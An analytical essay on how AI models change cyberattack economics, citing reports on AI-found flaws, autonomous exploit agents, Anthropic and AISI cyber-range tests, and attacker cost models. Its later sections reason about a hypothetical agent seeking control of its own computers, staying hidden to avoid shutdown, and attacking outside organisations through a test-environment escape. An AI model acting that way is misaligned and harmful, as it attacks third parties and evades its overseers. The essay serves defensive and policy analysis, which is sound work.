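VulnCheck counted how many flaws found with AI attackers later used. Patrick Garrity, one of its researchers, combined his own list of CVEs credited to Anthropic with a list from the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative. Attackers had exploited 14 (1.3%) of the 1,061 flaws on the combined list, and VulnCheck had seen four of the 14 used against its own decoy machines.

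VulnCheck considers this close to the general rate of 1.4% and concludes that flaws found with AI are not inherently more likely to attract attackers. But with only 14 cases, the underlying rate could be from about 0.7% to 2.2%.

The two percentages are also hard to compare because the 1.4% mixes flaws of all ages, whereas the 1.3% follows a fixed group, many of which have probably not been public for long. VulnCheck's ratio implies about 35,000 new CVEs in the first half of 2026, of which attackers exploited roughly 200, or about 0.6%, within 31 days of publication. If most of the 1,061 flaws were only a month or two old, attackers exploited them about twice as often as other new flaws, but the gap could disappear if most were older. AI researchers may also concentrate on widely used software such as Windows and the Linux kernel, where any flaw is more valuable.

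A larger problem is that defenders made most of these discoveries. Researchers who find a flaw with AI announce it and credit the AI, but criminals have no reason to tell anyone. If a security company later catches them exploiting such a flaw, the CVE may not mention AI. VulnCheck's comparison therefore shows what happens after a defender discloses a flaw, but not how often attackers find their own.

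Anthropic's figures are also open to interpretation. In May 2026, the company reported 23,019 findings from Project Glasswing, its programme for finding flaws with a model it had not released to the public. VulnCheck could trace only 126 to published CVEs, and knew of attacks on only one. Anthropic's public ledger still had the 1,611 entries it began with, even though more than 150 findings had passed their disclosure deadline. VulnCheck concludes that the available evidence doesn't justify the publicity.

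That is fair criticism of the disclosures, but attacks on the 126 published flaws are poor evidence of whether the nearly 23,000 findings without a CVE are harmless. Some of those findings may be duplicates or false alarms, but others may be real flaws that software makers haven't fixed yet, which an attacker with a comparable model might also find.

### The first known criminal zero-day made with AI

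Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) reports a case that VulnCheck's method would probably have missed, in which well-known criminal groups were planning to exploit a zero-day in a popular open-source, web-based system administration tool. The exploit, a Python script, bypassed the tool's two-factor authentication. It was the first zero-day exploit in an attacker's hands that Google believed was developed with AI.

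Google had "high confidence" that a model helped find the flaw and write the exploit, although it didn't think the model was its own Gemini. The script had the tidy structure and long explanatory notes typical of AI-written code, and it included an invented severity score. This is good evidence that a model wrote the script, but a person could have found the flaw and then asked a model to write the code.

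Google bases its conclusion that AI found the flaw on the type of flaw. The programmer had written an exception that contradicted the tool's own rule about when to require a second proof of identity. Automated testing tools usually look for crashes or unsafe handling of data, and this code had neither problem. Language models are better at noticing when a rule and its exception conflict. Human reviewers can notice that too, so Google's conclusion is plausible but less certain for the discovery than for the script.

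The criminals apparently never got much use from the exploit. Google warned the tool's maker and thinks this may have stopped the attack. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that mistakes in the attackers' implementation probably interfered. The exploit also required a valid username and password. The flaw was new, but the attackers planned to combine two familiar techniques, credential abuse and bypassing the second login check, against many targets at once.

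Google Threat Intelligence Group also found Chinese and North Korean groups using AI to look for flaws. One Chinese-linked group told Gemini to act as a security expert and examine router software. Other attackers experimented with an add-on for Claude that contained more than 85,000 past vulnerability cases and was meant to help the model reason like an experienced researcher. The North Korean group APT45 sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse publicly known flaws (CVEs) and test exploits for them. Google reported no completed zero-day from any of these efforts.

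Attackers may have used AI to develop zero-days in more than the one confirmed case. Google recognised the script in that case partly because nobody had removed the model's explanatory notes, although doing so takes only a few minutes. More careful attackers may have left no signs of AI use.

### Speed, scale and skill

Google's later findings are mostly about familiar attacks happening faster. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* describes a suspected criminal who broke into an organisation's cloud systems and set up a group of AI agents there. The agents took thousands of credentials in under six hours, fixing their own errors and changing internet addresses without an operator. Nobody ran the same campaign without AI, so the six-hour figure doesn't show how much faster AI made it.

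By November 2026 Google had found attackers who could go from the release of a patch to an attack without human involvement. TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* describes a system called exploit_agent, which investigators discovered on an unsecured server. The system compared software before and after a patch, identified the flaw the patch had fixed, wrote an exploit and launched it. The operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

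Attackers have long studied patches in this way, but a model can do it continuously. According to NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes*, models are especially suited to the work because the old and new code, the release notes and any published research narrow the search. Someone looking for a zero-day has to examine much more code without knowing whether it contains a flaw.

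The same Google report covers attacks in August 2026 on PaperCut, software that manages office printing. Four days after two flaws in the software became public, a campaign exploiting them hit hundreds of organisations, according to GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet attacks. In one case the attacker gained control of the victim's whole network within minutes of getting in. Google thinks the attacker probably used AI to build the exploits and choose targets. An organisation that patched within CISA's shortest deadline of three days would have escaped, but in Verizon's data most cases of listed flaws were still unfixed after seven days.

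John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, says in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* that attackers still mostly pursue known, unfixed problems, but much faster and at much greater scale. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* quotes a similar judgement from the November report, that "the mechanics of the intrusions remain the same". Google has a commercial interest in the claim about speed, since its *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* presents the findings alongside its own AI security products. Its admission that the methods are old is more convincing because new methods would presumably help it sell more software.

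The evidence that AI has increased the scale of attacks is weaker than the evidence that it has made them faster. The PaperCut attacks had hundreds of victims, while Cl0p's MOVEit campaign affected more than 2,700 organisations in 2023, before any of these tools appeared. Agents also leave plenty of recognisable traces at present. Google found that attackers were accepting this in exchange for speed, though it expected them to become stealthier and forecast sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks within three to six months.

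AI has probably widened the group of people who can attempt complicated attacks. Anthropic found that the least-skilled attackers it studied used about 16 techniques on average, compared with about 20 for the most skilled. The gap was presumably wider before AI, but there is no earlier figure for comparison. These counts also don't show how many of the techniques worked.

So far, AI has changed the speed of attacks and probably the range of people who can carry them out, but it has had little visible effect on the techniques, with orchestration by an agent as the main exception. Premise 1 still holds on its broad reading. On the narrow reading, which depends on whether the flaw was public, the latest figures are less reassuring. NTN24 gives Google's average as 8 zero-days a month in 2025 and 11 a month in 2026, followed by a jump to 22 in August. That implies between 88 and 99 in the first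 eight months of 2026, depending on whether the average includes August, compared with the 90 Google counted in all of 2025. The totals don't show how many of these flaws attackers found with AI, and one unusual month may not be the start of a trend.

Attacks on patched flaws and attacks with zero-days can both increase as AI makes exploits cheaper. Suppose the price of an exploit for a patched flaw falls from $3,000 to $100, while the price of a zero-day exploit falls from $200,000 to $50,000. The zero-day goes from 67 times the price of the other exploit to 500 times, but the extra cost of choosing it falls from $197,000 to $49,900. For a gang with 10,000 targets worth $50 each, the zero-day would now pay for itself if it raised the success rate by 10 percentage points, instead of 39. Known flaws could therefore remain the usual choice for most attackers, even as zero-days became affordable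 for many who could not justify one before.

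## Whether a superhuman agent would face the same incentives

Premise 4 holds that a superhuman agent would make the same choices as human attackers because it would face the same incentives, but its choices might differ if exploits cost it much less. The gang with 10,000 targets worth $50 each could justify a $200,000 exploit only if it raised the success rate by at least 40 percentage points. A $2,000 exploit would need to raise the rate by only 0.4 points, or 40 extra infections. An agent that paid $2,000 could therefore be as careful with money as the gang and still replace an old exploit soon after owners began to patch.

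Developers have reported costs near $2,000, though only for part of the job.

### Finding a flaw and building the exploit

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tested the model before giving it to a limited group of partners. The testers put a program and its source code on an isolated machine, asked the model to find a security flaw, and let it read the code and run experiments. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000. Those runs uncovered a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash machines remotely, plus several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

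If "several dozen" means about 40, each finding cost about $500. That figure is a poor guide to the price of a break-in, because many flaws don't give an attacker access. The OpenBSD flaw only crashes machines. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a widely used video library, cost about $10,000, and the researchers doubt that the 16-year-old flaw they describe would be easy to turn into a working exploit. In the Linux kernel, the model found flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but the kernel's layers of defence prevented several thousand scans from producing a working remote exploit.

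One of Anthropic's benchmarks allows a rough estimate of the cost of a more serious flaw. The model made one run at each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source software, and in ten cases it took complete control of what a fully patched program did next. If those runs cost $20 each, like the ones on OpenBSD, each success cost about $14,000. The gang would then need a gain of 2.8 percentage points. The $20 is a guess, since the benchmark's runs may have been shorter, and controlling a program in a test isn't the same as having a reliable exploit for a company's server.

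The cost of writing an exploit has fallen more clearly. The model wrote exploits for two publicly known Linux flaws, one for under $1,000 in half a day and the other for under $2,000 in less than a day. At the pace RAND measured, a human specialist would cost about $33,000. Writing an exploit also takes less skill now. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for one in the evening and had a working exploit by morning.

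The comparison with RAND makes the model look somewhat better than it should. Both Linux exploits help only someone who already has access to the machine, and both need a permission that most hardened machines disable. The researchers also chose these two examples from a larger set of attempts, more than half of which succeeded. If failures cost as much as successes, the expected price of a working exploit would be higher, but less than double.

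Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* points out similar limits in a test on the Firefox browser. Mythos Preview produced working exploits in 181 of 250 trials, while an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, did so in two. However, every trial started from a crash that someone had already found, the test setup left out the browser's sandbox (which confines a compromised page), and nobody outside Anthropic has replicated the result.

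A usable new exploit could therefore cost several times $2,000. Even at $20,000, the gang would need a gain of only four points.

### Small programs and individual victims

Cheaper labour also changes which victims are worth attacking. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) argue that attackers have had to choose between studying one rich victim closely and doing the same thing to millions of people, because studying millions of people closely cost too much. Large language models might make it affordable. Carlini and colleagues predict that attackers will start to profit from rarely used software and from extortion tailored to each victim.

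The prediction about software depends on fixed costs. An exploit for a program with 10,000 users is cheaper to develop than one for a program with 10 million, but not a thousand times cheaper, so attackers mostly ignore the smaller program. Honest researchers ignore it too, because finding its flaws earns them little money or recognition. Flaws that are easy to find can therefore survive in small programs for years.

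To test this, the researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the code of 200 Chrome extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. The model reported flaws in 54 of them. People checked the reports and confirmed 19, including three of high severity. The exercise cost $270, or $90 for each high-severity flaw.

The researchers thought this was still too expensive to tempt a criminal, but it may have been close to profitable. If each of the three extensions had 1,000 users and all of them could be exploited, an attacker would need to make 9 cents per user to recover the $270. Infected machines once sold for 10 to 18 cents each. But the $270 doesn't include the work of checking 54 reports or writing the exploits, which the model couldn't do. Mythos Preview could do much of that work a year later.

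The extortion experiment used half a million emails from Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the messages of 150 employees, one employee at a time, and asked it to describe the people that employee wrote to. It combined clues from many messages and correctly concluded that one man was having an affair with a colleague. Processing all the emails would cost several thousand dollars. At $3,000, that is $20 per employee, and a blackmailer who found only one such secret would have to get $3,000 for it to break even.

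Other searches were much cheaper. A model could look through a person's photographs for about a cent per photograph. In Florêncio and Herley's example, looking up the names of people's dogs to guess their bank passwords would have been profitable only if it cost less than 10 cents a person. A model that could find the name in fewer than ten photographs would cost less than that, provided the attacker already had the photographs.

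These experiments used models that are now old, and the paper's view that models were not yet good at finding zero-days in popular software was out of date within about a year. The economic argument holds up better because it depends only on a fall in the cost of reading and adapting. But it applies only to attackers who want money. The researchers excluded states, reasoning that they already have all the resources they need.

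### The rest of the attack

Most of the cost of a large operation would remain even if the exploit were free. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, by Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), breaks down the cost of 13 very damaging attacks since 2010, including Stuxnet and the Equifax breach. Ten of Google's offensive security experts estimated how many days a Google security specialist of median skill would need to repeat each stage without AI. The researchers converted the days into money at $500,000 a year and called a stage a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of an attack's total cost.

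| Stage | Average share of cost | Attacks where it was a bottleneck, out of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponization (preparing malware and exploits) | 36% | 9 |
| Reconnaissance (studying the target) | 19% | 7 |
| Actions on objectives (theft, sabotage or spying) | 18% | 5 |
| Exploitation | 10% | 4 |
| Delivery | 8% | 4 |
| Command and control (directing the malware remotely) | 6% | 3 |
| Installation | 3% | 2 |

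If AI cut the cost of weaponization by 99%, from $200,000 to $2,000, the average attack would still cost 64% as much as before. If reconnaissance were also free, the attack would cost 45% as much as it originally did. The total cost could fall a hundredfold only if AI also did nearly all the work of the later stages.

The shares are rough, because only one or two experts estimated them for each attack and the 2020 SolarWinds espionage campaign alone raises the share for actions on objectives from 11% to 18%. The attacks were also exceptional. An ordinary ransomware gang that rents its tools presumably spends a smaller share on weaponization, so cheap exploits would save it less.

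The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has used simulated networks called cyber ranges to measure how well models handle the later stages of an attack. One range, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. A newer version of the model did better in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* and also completed Cooling Tower, an attack on an industrial control system. Neither range had active defenders, and the attacker started with access to the network.

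Zero Energy, the range in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), has stronger defences and no planted route to the target. The table's run counts for that range come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

| Range | Model | When reported, 2026 | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | April | 3 of 10 |
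| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 12 of 12 |

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of $168 and 15.4 hours for a successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra, and $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. A human specialist paid $1,500 a day would work less than an hour for $168. The models also devised new techniques for problems they couldn't otherwise solve, something AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

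Zero Energy was still easier than a well-run company's network. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and the network had automated protection but no security team. Although the models had no passwords, a router fault let them reach protected systems that should have been harder to get to. The network was also small and used no cloud services. The $168 therefore covers taking over a network from a good starting position with nobody watching, but not getting into the network in the first place.

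A larger budget might also help an attacker breach a hard target. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an AISI paper based on the two earlier ranges, reports that each doubling of computing power added about the same amount of progress, with no plateau. An attacker would soon stop paying for doublings against a low-value target, but could afford many of them against a very valuable one.

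### Getting caught and losing a secret flaw

It is much less clear whether the expected penalty for being caught would shrink. The police could still arrest the person running an agent. An agent acting for itself might lose everything if its developer noticed and shut it down, so it could have more reason than a criminal to stay hidden.

AISI's results don't help much here because none of the three ranges had people who would respond to an alarm. On the April range, setting off alerts carried no penalty. An agent that avoids alarms will probably take longer and give up some routes, so success rates could be lower and costs higher against a real security team. Rodriguez and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on avoiding detection, and it solved 40% of those challenges but only about 6% of the ones on exploiting flaws. The model is old and the test had only 50 challenges in total, but the result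 doesn't support the idea that stealth will be the last skill to develop.

Each use of a zero-day risks exposing the secret flaw, and the expected loss depends on the cost of a replacement. Suppose the chance of exposure is 5% per use. If a replacement costs $200,000, each use costs an expected $10,000, so the attacker shouldn't use it on a target worth $5,000. If a replacement costs $2,000, the expected loss is only $100, and attacking the same target is worthwhile. Human attackers have saved zero-days for targets where nothing else works, but an agent that could replace them quickly and cheaply would have little reason to.

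### Where a stolen password still wins

Even if a superhuman agent can develop new exploits easily, it has no reason to create one for an account whose password it already has, because the exploit wouldn't improve its chance of success. The same is true of a server that has gone unpatched for three years.

The agent will often be unsure whether an old method still works, so its average cost depends on which method it tries first. Suppose a stolen login costs $10 and works one time in five, while a custom attack costs $168 and works nine times in ten. Trying the login first costs about $144 on average (10 + 0.8 × 168), while starting with the custom attack costs $169 (168 + 0.1 × 10). The agent gets in 92% of the time either way, so it would try the login first if it wanted to save money.

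Even a small risk of detection can make it better to start with a custom attack. Suppose a failed login sometimes alerts the defenders and ends the attack, while a failed custom attack doesn't. If the target is worth $10,000, the agent should start with the custom attack once the chance of an alert exceeds about 0.35%. If the target is worth $100, the custom attack never pays, whatever the risk, because it costs more than the target is worth. So the same agent would keep to known methods against low-value targets and might use new ones against valuable targets.

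Breach counts would then look much as they do now, because weak targets far outnumber valuable ones. Similar counts would not be reassuring if most of the harm came from attacks on the valuable targets.

Known flaws also become more attractive when exploits are easier to write. A model can now turn a published patch into a working exploit in a day or less, while most runs that search for undiscovered flaws find nothing useful. An agent that wants to break into as many organisations as possible might therefore do best by watching for new patches and attacking organisations that are slow to install them. Attackers using AI have already begun to do this.

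A model might also reuse old methods because it has read about them. When Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to exploit known Linux flaws, the model referred in a few cases to walkthroughs that other people had published. This reason for reuse differs from the one in premise 2, and a lower price for new exploits wouldn't necessarily weaken it.

Zero Energy shows that the newest models can find their own route when nobody has planted one for them. It can't show which of these tendencies is stronger, because AISI didn't plant an easy route beside a hard one and observe which the models took.

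### Agents with other goals

The calculations so far assume that the agent wants money and can choose other targets. An agent might instead want one particular thing, such as control of the computers it runs on. If it values success as much as a company would value $1 billion, raising its chance of success by one percentage point is worth $10 million. It would then choose the method most likely to work, whether the exploit cost $2,000 or $200,000.

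A superhuman agent might still choose a known method, because old exploits have had years of use and their faults are familiar. The skilled groups that Di Tizio and colleagues studied mostly exploited public flaws, although some could surely have used zero-days. But those groups run many operations and have a limited supply of zero-days, so they have good reason to save them. An agent that had one target and could easily find more zero-days would have no such reason. If it planned no further attacks, it would lose nothing when defenders later discovered the flaw.

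The need for secrecy is also a reason to use new exploits. Defenders have signatures for known exploits and watch for them, so an agent that had to avoid detection might choose to find or buy a new flaw even where an old one would work. It might also decide that a valid login is less noticeable than any exploit. The better choice would depend on what the target monitors.

Some agents have no stake in the cost of an attack. AISI gave the models in Zero Energy only an objective and paid for the computing. A criminal who gets stuck can move on to an easier victim, but an agent with a single assigned task can't complete it by attacking somebody else. Unless it has been instructed or trained to economise, it has no obvious reason to stop before the budget runs out. The models also used the router fault, which AISI had left by mistake. That was harmless in a simulation with no internet connection.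 If a test environment did have a way out, an agent might attack an outside organisation that no criminal would have thought worth attacking, merely because something on its servers would help the agent finish the task.

The record of criminal break-ins is weak evidence of how such agents would behave, because it mostly describes people who could give up and choose another target. State espionage is a closer comparison, but even spies are limited by budgets and by superiors who worry about scandal.

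### Cheaper defence

Defenders can use the same models, and their costs are falling too. The first partners in Project Glasswing found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software within about a month, according to Anthropic. Several said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical severity. AISI used a range of models to look for mistakes in the setup of its own research platform, and found and fixed several real ones in two weeks.

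Every flaw that defenders fix makes the next one more expensive for an attacker. Suppose a program contains 100 flaws that an agent could find and exploit for $2,000 each, and the agent is equally likely to find any of them. If defenders have already fixed 80, only one in five of the flaws it finds will still work, and a usable exploit will cost $10,000. The gang would then need a gain of two percentage points instead of 0.4. To raise the cost back to $200,000, defenders would have to fix 99 of the 100.

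Defenders might do better than this in practice. If attackers and defenders use similar models, both will tend to find the same flaws first, so the early fixes would remove the flaws an attacker was most likely to find. The maker of a program can also search it before release, when no attacker has a copy. For similar reasons, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues expect defenders to have the advantage in the long run, after a difficult transition. They work for a company that sells such models, but the argument doesn't depend on trusting them.

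Fixing flaws takes longer than finding them. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, software makers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws it had found. Organisations must then install each patch, and Verizon found that most cases of listed flaws remain unfixed after a week. Attackers can also use a new patch to locate the flaw it fixes. A surge in discoveries by defenders could therefore help organisations that update within hours but harm those that take a month.

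This would move many flaws from the unknown group to the known one. Attackers could then use listed flaws even more than they do today, because there would be so many new ones to choose from.

### Writing a hazard list for such an agent

A list of specific flaws or exploits would protect less and less against an agent that could use a new one on each valuable target. A list of technique classes should last longer. The exploits that Carlini, Cheng and colleagues describe used well-understood techniques, even where the flaws and the ways of combining them were new. They add that most human exploit writers don't invent techniques either. In Zero Energy, the models did devise new techniques, but the goal was still the ordinary one of recovering the stored form of an administrator's password.

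A class as wide as T1190 is useful only if it comes with a defence that works against every flaw in the class. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues distinguish defences that make an attack tedious from those that impose a hard barrier, and expect the tedious kind to weaken because a model doesn't tire of repetitive work. Their own results show that the two are hard to tell apart. They count a Linux feature that randomises memory locations as a hard barrier, yet the model got past it several times by combining flaws. The kernel's defences as a whole did hold against remote attack.

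Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave British organisations similar advice after the Zero Energy result. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that he told them to disconnect systems that don't need internet access, protect administrators' accounts, keep tested backups and be ready to isolate compromised machines. Organisations can take all of these measures without knowing which flaw the attacker will use. Haigh said that only the urgency of the advice was new. He also wanted organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours, which very few can do now.

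A broad category in a developer's safety framework, such as "damaging cyberattack", should stay relevant, but the tests for it go out of date much faster. AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy cyber range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, but GPT-6.2 Astra did so in five hours, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. A developer that had tied its strictest safeguards to that range would have needed them sooner than AISI expected.

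Thresholds based on cost might hold up better. Rodriguez and colleagues propose tracking the price of a "basket" of typical attacks, much as statisticians track inflation with a basket of shopping. A developer could then strengthen its safeguards when a model made an attack, such as taking over a defended network, ten times cheaper, whatever method it used. But the basket is itself a list, drawn largely from past attacks. Price indexes become less accurate when shoppers switch to goods outside the basket, and attackers would also switch as relative prices changed. The researchers plan to keep updating their basket, but updates help only after somebody has seen what attackers switched to.

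ATT&CK also needs an entry for the combination of steps. Guru and colleagues say that Anthropic is talking to MITRE about how ATT&CK could cover agents that link the stages of an attack and decide what to do next. The company is also developing ways to detect that behaviour directly, without waiting for a numbered technique.

To look for unlisted methods before an attacker uses them, testers can set a goal without specifying the method. AISI did this in Zero Energy, and the models came up with new techniques because they had to find their own route. They would have had no reason to invent any if AISI had tested only whether they could follow known attack paths.
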